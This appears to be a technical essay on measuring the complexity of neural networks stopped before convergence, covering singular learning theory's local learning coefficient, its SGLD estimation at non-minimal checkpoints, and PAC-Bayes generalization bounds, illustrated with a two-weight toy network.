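# Complexity measures for neural networks whose training has not converged

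## What it means to ask how complex an unfinished network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A complexity measure is a number meant to summarise how much the network took from its examples, or how intricate a rule it now follows. The number of parameters is a good enough measure for simple statistical models, but not for neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers can prune away many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to copy it, so the information a network holds has little to do with how many weights it has.

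There are several competing measures of a network's complexity. Some are based on how steeply the error rises around the trained weights, some on how far the network can be compressed, and some on theorems about performance on new data. The learning coefficient, the central quantity in a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory, is the rate at which the set of near-optimal weights shrinks as the standard for "near-optimal" tightens. It is defined relative to a minimum of the error, but engineers usually stop training a large network before it reaches one. It is then unclear what the learning coefficient, or any of the other measures, would be measuring.

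### Losses, distributions and curvature

We can treat a network with weights w as a probability distribution that assigns a probability to each possible output y given an input x. Its loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct output. Squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses, both fit this description. The training loss is the average over the training examples. The population loss is the expected loss on new data from the same source, and the generalization gap is the population loss minus the training loss.

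The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats with natural logarithms or in bits with base 2. It is zero only when the two agree. The population loss equals the KL divergence from the data source to the network plus a constant that depends on the noise in the data, so lowering this loss brings the network closer to the source.

Many complexity measures need distributions over weights. A prior is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, and a posterior is one chosen after. Every setting of the weights computes some function, so a prior over weights induces a prior over functions. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this induced prior controls how a model generalizes.

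Two matrices describe how a network behaves near a given set of weights. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss. Its positive eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the loss curves upward, and its negative eigenvalues to directions in which it curves downward. The Fisher information matrix measures how quickly the network's output distribution changes as the weights move, and it has no negative eigenvalues. Unlike the Hessian, it depends only on the network and the inputs, not on how well the network fits the data. The Hessian of the population loss equals the Fisher matrix at weights that reproduce the source distribution exactly, but generally not elsewhere, so the difference between them matters for a network that does not yet fit the data well.

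### A network with two weights

Take the smallest network that shows the difficulty. It has one input, two weights in a row and no other parts, so that

y = a·b·x + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Let the data come from the same formula with a true product of 1, and let x have mean 0 and variance 1. Two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by d have a KL divergence of d²/2. Here the means differ by (ab − 1)x, and averaging over x gives an excess loss, the population loss above its lowest possible value, of (ab − 1)²/2.

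Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curve. The gradient of the loss, the vector of its slopes in a and b, is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). Suppose training stops at a = b = 0.5. The product is 0.25, the excess loss is 0.75²/2 = 0.281 nats, and the gradient is (−0.375, −0.375), so raising either weight would still lower the loss. The network has learned the function 0.25x, a line with a quarter of the right slope.

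The pair (5, 0.05) has the same product, so it computes the same function and has the same loss, but its gradient is (−0.0375, −3.75), about seven times as long. Moving along the curve ab = 0.25 doesn't change the output, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue there, and it has one at every other point for the same reason. Lau and colleagues follow the mathematician Sumio Watanabe in calling a model "regular" if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues, and "singular" otherwise. The two-weight network is singular, as are neural networks in general.

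We can also measure training time by letting each weight change at a rate equal to minus its slope, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With a budget of about 1.75 units of time, a run that starts at a = b = 0.1 ends at (0.5, 0.5). It would need about another 2.85 units to bring the product to 0.99.

### Three meanings of "converged"

Convergence may mean that a network's loss has stopped falling, that the gradient is zero, or that the weights are at a minimum of the population loss. Each of these conditions is harder to establish than the one before it.

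A flat loss curve is the weakest evidence that training has converged. If the two-weight network starts at a = b = 0.01 instead, the excess loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.490 over the first 2.3 units of time, and someone watching the curve might well stop training. Over the next 4.6 units it falls to 0.00005. Larger networks also have such plateaus. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) reports that the language model BERT-Base went for long stretches of training without improving and then improved again. The experimenters suspected that the model was under-trained, so they raised their early-stopping patience from 1,500 to 7,500. The paper also notes that most training schedules shrink the step size towards zero, which flattens the loss curve wherever the weights happen to be.

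The gradient may stay large even when the loss has levelled off permanently. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, presented early evidence that the weights keep making large movements through flat regions after the loss appears to have converged. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, measured the gradient directly for an image classifier trained on ImageNet and a language model trained on Wikipedia text, and found that the loss settled but the gradient did not go to zero. With a smaller step size and 300 passes over ImageNet, the loss dropped further but the gradient got no smaller. They explain this by proposing that the weights keep oscillating while the loss, averaged over time, holds steady. The gradient did vanish on CIFAR-10, a small image collection that a network can fit completely, so the finding concerns models that are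 too small for their data, as large language models are.

*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the weights settle at a point and proves a link between generalization and the stability of an algorithm's long-run behaviour. The theory concerns what happens as training time goes to infinity, so it does not cover a run that stops at 1.75 units.

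The gradient norms that engineers log during training are poor evidence of whether training has converged, because each comes from a small batch of examples. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, showed the norm more than doubling late in the training of a 120-million-parameter language model, and traced the rise to an interaction between weight decay, normalization layers and the step-size schedule. Defazio notes that when a model sees each token only once, batch gradients should not approach zero even near a minimum, because the labels are noisy.

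A zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum. At a = b = 0 the two-weight network has a gradient of exactly zero, but it outputs 0 for every input and has an excess loss of 0.5. The loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if they move in opposite directions, so the origin is a saddle point. For linear networks like this one, *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) proves that every point of zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle from which some path leads down to the global minimum. No such theorem covers the networks people deploy, so their curvature has to be measured. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 language-model runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Small batches exaggerate negative curvature,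 and their estimator corrects for this. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue was persistently negative, which rules out a minimum even though, after the opening phase of training, its size stayed below a tenth of the largest positive eigenvalue.

Their Hessian averages over the whole training set, so the result concerns the training loss, whose minima differ from those of the population loss. With 100 examples, the two-weight network's training loss is lowest where the product of the weights typically differs from 1 by about 0.1, and the expected excess loss there is about 0.005. A network can therefore be fully trained for practical purposes without reaching the point where the learning coefficient is defined.

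### Why budgets end training early

This matters mainly because developers stop training large networks early on purpose, to reach a given loss with the least computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that, for a fixed amount of computation, training should stop when the loss is about 10% above its converged value. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of convergence, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less computation.

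Later work moved the optimum. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the language models of the day were "significantly undertrained" and that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The revised rule still stops early. Its usual form, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives it, is

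loss = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β),

for N parameters and D tokens, with E a floor that nothing removes. Computation is proportional to N·D. Minimising the loss at fixed N·D gives α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β), and scaling N and D equally corresponds to α = β. The two removable terms are then the same size at the optimum. On this formula, a network trained at the best ratio stops with half of its removable loss still open to further tokens. That extrapolates a fitted curve far beyond the data, so the half is rough, but the direction is not in doubt.

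In this literature, "undertrained" refers to the ratio of training tokens to parameters, and a model well past the best ratio can still be underfit, meaning that its training stopped while its loss could fall further. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best ratio for a fixed training budget at about 20 tokens per parameter and the ratio for Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900, a deliberate excess meant to produce a small model that is cheap to run. Yet Meta reported that its 8B and 70B models were still improving log-linearly after up to 15 trillion tokens, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"* (2024).

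Once fresh text runs out, further training can only repeat the same tokens. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrink fast. With repeated passes, the training loss can keep falling after the population loss has stopped.

An unfinished network is easy to confuse with a network that could never match its data. A data source is realizable if some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly, as a = b = 1 does in the example. If the source is instead y = x + 0.5(x² − 1) + noise, with x standard normal, no setting reproduces it. The best value of ab is still 1, and a network that reaches it is at a minimum, with zero gradient and a KL divergence of 0.25 from the truth. The network that stopped at (0.5, 0.5) on the original source has a KL divergence of 0.281. The two are about equally wrong, but more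 training helps only the one that stopped early. Real data are presumably never exactly realizable, so a large language model has both problems, and dropping the assumption of realizability from a theorem does not by itself account for early stopping.

### What a complexity number describes, and what it is for

Arguments about complexity often conflate three objects. The first is the function the network computes, which is 0.25x in the example. A measure of it has to give (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) the same value. The second is the pair of weights as an encoding of that function, and here the two pairs may differ in complexity. An error of 0.01 in b shifts the product by 0.005 at (0.5, 0.5) and by 0.05 at (5, 0.05), so b needs ten times the precision at (5, 0.05). The third is the model class relative to the data, which here means all the functions a·b·x set against a source of slope 1. A measure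 of the class has the same value whether training stopped at 0.25x, at x or at the origin. Lau and colleagues describe the global learning coefficient as the complexity of the model class relative to the true distribution, and offer the local version as a measure of one network within the class.

These distinctions determine what a complexity measurement of an unfinished network describes, though they can seem minor for a finished one. If someone continues training the example network to (1, 1) and measures complexity there, the result describes the function x, which the stopped network does not compute.

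How to measure a network's complexity depends as much on the purpose as on the network. Bounding the generalization gap requires a theorem. Wilson sets out bounds in which the expected error is at most the training error plus a term for how compressible the network is. These bounds hold for a network found by any optimizer, so the network need not be at a minimum. But a small gap does not imply a low loss. If a and b are both fixed at 0.5 before any data arrive, the expected gap is exactly zero, while the excess loss is still 0.281.

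Ranking checkpoints by complexity is less demanding than measuring their complexity, since only the order has to be right. Lau and colleagues use their estimates this way for an image network whose true coefficients are unknown. With everything else equal, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. Most of those networks had reached zero training loss. When networks stop training early, the comparison also depends on where each one stopped. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for accuracy tables, where a difference between two final checkpoints may reflect only where training "happened to stop", and it compares whole training curves instead. A complexity score from a single checkpoint has the same problem.

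The most ambitious use of a complexity measure is to claim that the function a network learned is simple, but a measure defined relative to a model class can rank functions in the wrong order. Lau and colleagues construct a case with one weight w between 0 and 1, where the output is w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The identity is plainly the simpler function. Yet the mixture is within 1% of the lookup table for every w below 0.56, and within 1% of the identity only for w above 0.9987. The learning coefficient is therefore 1/16 for the table and 1/2 for the identity, and since lower means simpler, the table counts as simpler for this model. They call the example contrived and suspect that the two kinds of simplicity may agree in real networks, where weights behave more like source code than like a setting that blends two fixed functions, but they leave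 that question to future work.

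## The learning coefficient and why it needs a minimum

The coefficients 1/16 and 1/2 in that example are exponents. To calculate one, we need to find a point with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood and let a tolerance go to zero. For a network whose training stopped early, the same calculation returns numbers unrelated to what the network learned.

### The volume law

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and take a ball around w* small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is below L(w*) + ε. Watanabe found the form this volume takes as ε goes to zero, and Lau and colleagues adapted his result to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

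V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithm drops out. The constant c depends on the curvature and the prior. If we replace the ball with the whole weight space and take w* to be a global minimum, the exponent is the global learning coefficient, which equals the smallest LLC among the global minima. The local version is more practical because, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, we rarely have access to global minimisers, but it still requires a local minimiser.

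When λ is small, the near-optimal region still has plenty of volume at small tolerances ε. Specifying that region takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the fraction of the ball's volume it occupies. With m = 1, each halving of ε adds λ bits.

The loss w1² + w2² has its minimum at the origin, and the points with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε to the first power, so the exponent λ is 1. This is an example of the regular case, where the data determine all d weights and λ is always d/2.

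The loss w1²·w2⁴ is zero along both axes. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε when |w1| < √ε/w2². If |w2| is below ε^(1/4), this holds for every w1 in the square, which gives a band of area 4ε^(1/4). Integrating the region's width, 2√ε/w2², over the remaining values of w2 adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the region has an area of 0.76, out of 4 for the whole square, while the disc from the first loss has an area of about 0.0003.

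Up to a factor of 2, the loss of the two-weight network is w1²·w2² when the true slope is 0. The same integral gives 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)) for w1²·w2², so λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity is m = 2.

### Free energy

The exponent matters to Bayesian statisticians because of one integral. Weight each point in the ball by its prior probability times exp(−n·L_n(w)), where L_n is the training loss on n examples, and add everything up. Minus the logarithm of the total is the free energy F, and a region with lower free energy holds more posterior probability. Points whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral comes to roughly exp(−n·L_n(w*))·V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm and inserting the volume law gives

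F = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + bounded terms.

The first term penalizes poor fit and the second penalizes complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the balance between them shifts with the amount of data. Suppose one minimum has λ = 1 and another has λ = 5 but a loss lower by 0.01. The simpler minimum has the lower free energy until 0.01·n exceeds 4·log n, at about 3,200 examples, after which the more complex one does. The exponent λ also sets the leading term in the length of a code for the data.

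The expansion holds when the loss is an analytic function of the weights, w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good minimum nearby, and the log-likelihood ratios satisfy a bound on their variance. The variance bound holds automatically if the source is realizable. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume the bound for real data.

### The exponent on a slope

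In the running example, the excess loss is (ab − 1)²/2, so the points near the minimum (1, 1) with excess loss at most ε form a strip along the curve ab = 1. Inside a disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 1), the strip is about 0.2 long and 2√ε wide, so its area is about 0.4√ε. The exponent of ε gives λ = 1/2, half the value for a regular model with two weights, because moving along the curve does not change the loss. The definition does not require a perfect fit. The unrealizable source y = x + 0.5(x² − 1) + noise also gives λ = 1/2 at (1, 1), since its loss differs only by a constant.

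Stopping early is an obstacle to using the volume law, which Urdshals and colleagues state for a non-negative analytic function. The excess loss is non-negative only when we measure it from a minimum. If we measure it from (0.5, 0.5), it is negative on the side towards the valley.

Suppose we ignore this and collect the points with loss at most L + ε, where L is now the loss at (0.5, 0.5). As ε goes to zero, this set shrinks to the points with loss at most L, which fill about 48% of a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5). The volume approaches a positive constant, so the exponent is 0. The same is true at every point that is not a local minimum, because every ball around such a point contains a region of lower loss. If we used this exponent to measure complexity, all unfinished networks would count as maximally simple.

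We could instead collect the points whose loss is within ε of L in either direction. These form a band around the contour through (0.5, 0.5), about 0.2 long inside the disc and 2ε/0.53 wide, where 0.53 is the length of the gradient. The area is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1. The same holds on any smooth slope, whatever the number of weights: the contour has one dimension fewer than the weight space, and the band's thickness is proportional to ε. A network with a billion weights and a network with one would both score 1. At (5, 0.05) the band is about seven times thinner, but this changes only c. (The weights whose outputs stay close to 0.25x have a volume with exponent 1/2, but that volume depends on the network's behaviour and not on its loss.)

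The free-energy expansion breaks down too. The lowest loss in the disc is at its edge, near (0.571, 0.571), where the excess is 0.227, compared with 0.281 at the centre. The leading term of F is therefore n times the loss at the edge. Subtracting n times the loss at the centre and dividing by log n, as the expansion suggests, gives roughly −0.054·n/log n, which is below −50 at 10,000 examples and keeps falling as n grows.

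The limits raise a separate difficulty, even at a true minimum. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies V(ε) by a factor that stays between two constants. This factor can change the volume a lot at any fixed tolerance, but it does not affect the exponent. The LLC is independent of coordinates because it does not refer to a particular tolerance, whereas every practical estimate uses a finite tolerance and finite data.

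### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute the free energy of a large network directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from random samples of nearby weights. They draw the samples from a Gibbs posterior with an extra term that keeps them close to w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

Here β is an inverse temperature, which they set to 1/log n, and γ is the strength of a spring that pulls each sample back towards w*. The estimate is

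λ̂ = nβ·(average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*)).

This works because of the volume law. With m = 1, the density of points with excess loss e is proportional to e^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by exp(−nβ·e). The mean excess loss is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The chain starts at w*. At every step, the program computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves the weights slightly downhill, adds the pull of the spring and some random noise, and records the loss. It discards the losses from the early steps because the chain takes time to settle.

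The spring has a large effect. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact answer when the loss is quadratic. In the notation above, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½·nβμ/(nβμ + γ).

The contribution is close to ½ when the loss term is much stronger than the spring, and close to 0 when the spring is much stronger. The table shows the results of this kind of calculation for the two-weight network, assuming that the sampler follows the posterior exactly and that the training loss equals the population loss. One column uses 10,000 examples, β = 1/log n and a weak spring. The other uses the settings that Urdshals and colleagues chose for the Pythia language models, a family of open models with public training checkpoints.

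| Weights (a, b) | True LLC | Estimate, nβ = 1,086, γ = 1 | Estimate, nβ = 30, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | undefined | −532 | −0.08 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | undefined | −305 | −0.85 |
| (5, 0.05) | undefined | −305 | −7.4 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

At the minimum, the weak spring gives the right value and the strong spring gives a sixth of it. On the slope, the estimate is negative. With a weak spring, the samples move down into the valley, so their average loss is far below the starting point's, and the estimate is mostly −nβ times the starting point's excess loss over the minimum. With a strong spring, the samples shift downhill but stay near the starting point, and the slope contributes roughly −(nβ)²·g²/γ, where g is the length of the gradient. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) compute the same function, but their estimates are −0.85 and −7.4.

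A negative estimate is therefore a useful warning that the starting point may not be a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that it is not one, because the chain has found a significant volume of lower loss. However, Lau and colleagues note that negative estimates can also occur at a true minimum, when the chain moves to a region of lower loss. A positive estimate does not prove that the starting point is a minimum. At the Pythia settings, the slope term is about −3g², where g is the length of the gradient. If the curved directions of a large network add up to 300 and its gradient has length 1, the estimate is 297, and the slope cannot be detected from that number alone.

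If SGLD's steps are too small, the chain does not settle and the estimate is too low, and if they are too large, the chain becomes unstable. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) warns that even a suitable step size is likely to introduce a bias that depends on it, because a chain with constant steps does not converge to the distribution it is meant to sample, even on strongly convex losses. The theorems that guarantee convergence require shrinking steps and long chains, and Urdshals and colleagues concede that some of the theorems' technical conditions fail for neural networks. They also report that β = 1/log n, the only theoretically justified setting, is too small for stable estimates on their models, and that the estimates change with β although in theory they should not.

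Researchers also choose very different spring strengths. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for their linear networks, Urdshals and colleagues used 300, and *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) used 10,000. That paper ran the estimator five times at each of three checkpoints (early, middle and late) and found that the results varied by less than 5%, but a spring strong enough to hold the samples almost still would also give consistent results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this problem in its own measurements. The spring outweighed the very small curvature of the directions under study, so the absolute size of the estimate could not distinguish a regular minimum from a singular one.

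### Two repairs for checkpoints

One way to stop the sampler from sliding downhill is to let it move only at right angles to the gradient at the starting point, so that the restricted loss has zero slope there. From (0.5, 0.5), the only permitted direction raises one weight and lowers the other, and after a distance t the loss has risen by 0.375t² + t⁴/8. The starting point is therefore a minimum of the restricted loss, and the exponent is 1/2.

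This looks like the right answer, but the function hardly changes along the permitted direction, and the loss rises there only because the contour ab = 0.25 bends away from the straight line. At any point with a = b = x, moving a distance t in this direction raises the loss by (1 − x²)·t²/2 + t⁴/8. The quadratic term vanishes as x approaches 1, so the exponent in this direction drops from 1/2 to 1/4 at the end of training. At exactly (1, 1), the gradient is zero, so the restriction disappears and the exponent over both directions is 1/2 again.

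The restriction does not always produce a minimum either. Removing one direction can remove at most one negative eigenvalue of the Hessian. If a checkpoint has two or more, as seems likely for the language models in which Cai and colleagues found persistent negative curvature, the loss still decreases along some permitted direction. No theorem connects the restricted estimate to free energy or generalization.

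The other repair keeps the sampler but reinterprets the estimate. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, ask whether the estimate might describe a simpler data source that the checkpoint has already fitted, rather than the real one. They write the probability of each continuation after each context as a matrix, then split the matrix into a sum of patterns, called modes, ordered by size. In English text, one large mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the continuation "to", and others supply closing brackets. Dropping every mode below some cutoff leaves a coarser, "effective" distribution.

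Their theorem bounds the gap between the estimate computed with the real distribution and the estimate computed with the effective one. It assumes that, throughout the region the chains visit, the gradients of the two population losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. With a constant step size, and leaving out terms that vanish with enough data, the gap is below

nβ·Q·A/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B,

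where Q limits how fast the loss can change and M limits how fast its gradient can change. The theorem also needs M to be below γ/(nβ), and it assumes large batches, which Chen and Murfet call a weakness since SGLD exists to allow small ones.

They check how realistic this is for experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with nβ = 10 and γ = 300, which require M to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a small image network, five times this limit. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, close to 150. If Q is 10, in line with the gradient norms they cite for large language models, and M is 20, the bound at their settings is 10A + 20B. To guarantee an error below 1, A and B would have to be no more than a few hundredths.

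The condition on M also makes nβμ smaller than γ in every direction, because M is at least as large as every curvature μ at the starting point. By the formula for a quadratic loss, each direction then contributes less than ¼, although a direction determined by the data should contribute ½. So wherever the theorem applies, the two estimates agree, but γ is too large for them to equal the LLC of either distribution, at least when the loss is close to quadratic.

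The result also does not show that the checkpoint is a minimum of the effective loss. Chen and Murfet "do not completely resolve this point" and argue only that the checkpoint is more plausibly a minimum of the effective loss than of the real one. If it is a minimum of the effective loss, the effective gradient there is zero, so the real gradient must be shorter than A. The result is therefore useful for a checkpoint only to the extent that its population gradient is already small.

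The running example fails this test at (0.5, 0.5). A coarser source with slope 0.25 would make that point a minimum with λ = 1/2, the result we want. But the gradients for the two sources differ there by 0.53 and the losses by 0.281, so the bound is at least 5.7 at Chen and Murfet's settings. An ideal sampler would return about 0.008 for the coarser source and −0.09 for the real one.

The idea fits the plateau near (0.01, 0.01) better. A source with slope 0 gives almost the same gradient there as the real source, with a difference of only 0.014. The losses differ by 0.5, which violates the assumption on B, but a constant difference cancels out of the estimator. The repair is therefore most convincing for a network that has levelled off after learning the common patterns and has almost no gradient towards the rare ones, and least convincing for one that stopped in the middle of a steady descent.

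Raising the inverse temperature β requires smaller values of A and B for the same guarantee, which means keeping more modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that β sets the resolution of the measurement, so rarer word pairs begin to affect the estimate as β rises. An LLC estimate at a checkpoint should therefore be reported with its β and γ, and estimates at different settings are not comparable.

### Estimates on trained and half-trained networks

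The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. The two-weight network is the smallest example. Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for the learning coefficients of deep linear networks, so Lau and colleagues could check their estimates against known values. They generated random networks with up to 40 layers and 100 million weights, created data from each, and ran the sampler. The estimates matched the formula closely, both at the weights that had generated the data and at weights that ordinary training had found from scratch.

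Those tests used weights at or very near minima, realizable data, and a sampler tuned separately for each range of sizes. They also compared an estimate at one randomly chosen minimum with the global coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient over all the minima. *From Global to Local* (2025) tightened this comparison in a benchmark for samplers. It separates special weight settings, where the local and global coefficients coincide, from generic ones, where they may differ, and calculates the local coefficient for the generic ones by a different method. No known answer exists for a network on a slope, so neither study provides one.

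No such formula exists for language models. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Their estimates were only in the hundreds, and they listed "unrealistic values for large networks" among the serious problems with current practice. Taken literally, the estimates mean that a few hundred extra bits would be enough to halve the tolerance on a model with billions of weights. A regular model with 6.9 billion weights would have λ = 3.45 billion. A singular model should have a lower λ, but nobody knows how much lower.

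Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints only within one model at fixed settings, hypothesizing that the errors do not distort the differences between checkpoints. They treat the close relation between the estimates and how well the models withstand compression as an independent check. In their data the estimates rose smoothly during training, except in the smallest models. We would expect a rise if the networks were becoming more complex, but a shrinking gradient can also produce one. In the table above, with the strong spring, the estimate falls from −0.08 at the start to −0.85 in mid-descent, then rises to 0.08 at the minimum, and most of that movement comes from the slope term. Fixed settings do not remove this effect, because the gradient changes between checkpoints.

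Work from 2026 checks the sampler more carefully. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports an LLC value only if it passes a calibration test. For each task, the experimenters try 25 combinations of step size and spring strength, running four chains for a total of 4,400 steps. They accept a combination only if the chains agree and yield enough nearly independent samples, then confirm the choice with a run about nine times as long. This guards against chains that have not settled, but it does not test whether the starting point is a minimum, because a strong spring can also make the four chains agree when they start on a slope.

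Ji and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the estimator during training, using all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B on the task of predicting the next closing bracket. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When the spring was strong enough to keep the predictions intact, the samples reflected only the spring.

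They responded by replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions to those of the perturbed model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, however far its training had progressed. They also perturbed only one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time and kept only samples that stayed within set limits, including a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. Because the new loss does not use the true data labels, the measurement describes how tightly the weights determine the network's current behaviour, not how hard a good solution is to specify.

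This removes the problem of the slope but not the problem of the limit, because the estimate should also approach λ as nβ grows. When Ji and colleagues sampled seven components directly at six checkpoints, only 405 of 630 pairs of runs passed their convergence checks, and the failures were concentrated at the largest values of nβ. They calculated the quadratic part of the estimate at larger values of nβ, and it kept growing, by a factor of about four for each tenfold increase in nβ and then faster. A well-defined coefficient would produce a plateau in that curve, and they found none.

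## PAC-Bayes bounds for any distribution over weights

Unlike the learning coefficient, PAC-Bayes bounds don't require a minimum of the loss or a tolerance that shrinks to zero. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the theorems give an upper bound on the population loss that holds for most random draws of the training data. The bounds apply to a distribution over weights, which we can use as a predictor, called a randomized network, by drawing new weights from it for every input. The distribution can be centred on a network whose training ended early just as well as on a finished one.

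### The theorem and its assumptions

Choose a prior P before seeing the data, and let Q be any posterior. Write L̂(Q) for the training loss averaged over weights drawn from Q, and L(Q) for the population loss averaged the same way. Suppose the loss on every example lies between 0 and 1, and the n examples are independent draws from one source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every Q satisfies

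L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this form in the late 1990s, and the constants here are those that Guedj (2026), in *On generalisation and learning*, gives. A tighter version, which Langford and Seeger developed and Maurer improved in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, compares the two losses as if they were the biases of two coins. Let

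kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The bound is then

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ B, with B = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

and the ceiling on L(Q) is the largest p for which kl(L̂(Q)‖p) is at most B. McAllester's form follows from this one because kl(q‖p) is never smaller than 2(p − q)². Guedj cites a 2021 result that, for bounded losses, no other way of comparing the two losses does better than kl, apart from a logarithmic term.

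The theorem assumes a bounded loss, which excludes squared error with Gaussian noise and the usual loss of a language model, since minus the logarithm of a probability can be arbitrarily large. To apply the theorem to the two-weight network we have to clip the loss, for instance by taking half the squared error on each example and capping it at 1. With x normally distributed, the expected clipped loss is about 0.47 for the stopped function 0.25x and 0.37 for the true function x. The difference is about 0.09, compared with 0.281 nats before clipping, and the guarantee covers only the clipped loss.

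Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. Wilson reports that later versions of the theorem allow both unbounded losses per token and dependence between tokens. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out that the prior P may depend on the data source, as long as it does not depend on the sample.

The theorem puts no condition on Q and holds for all Q at once. We can therefore look at the data, stop training when the loss seems low enough, and compute a bound at every checkpoint. All of these bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ.

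### Why the proof needs no minimum

Let D(w) be the generalization gap of the network with weights w. We want to control the average of D under Q, but Q depends on the data in a way we know nothing about. A change of measure moves the problem to the prior. For any bounded function h of the weights,

average of h under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(h) under P).

We set h = t·D, where t is a positive number chosen in advance. The posterior then appears on the right only in the KL term, and the rest involves only an average under the prior, which we fixed before seeing any data.

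The next step is concentration. At fixed weights w, the gap D(w) is the difference between an expected value and the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the average of exp(t·D(w)) over all possible samples to exp(t²/8n). Averaging over w under the prior leaves this limit unchanged, because the prior is the same for every sample. Markov's inequality adds that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(t·D) under P is at most exp(t²/8n)/δ. Substituting this into the change of measure and dividing by t gives

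L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/t + t/(8n).

This is the first bound that *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) proves, following Olivier Catoni. The best t depends on the KL divergence, which we learn only after seeing the data. McAllester's form has no t to choose, but it has an extra ln(2√n) term. To get the kl form, we replace t·D(w) in the exponent with n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)), whose exponential averages at most 2√n over samples.

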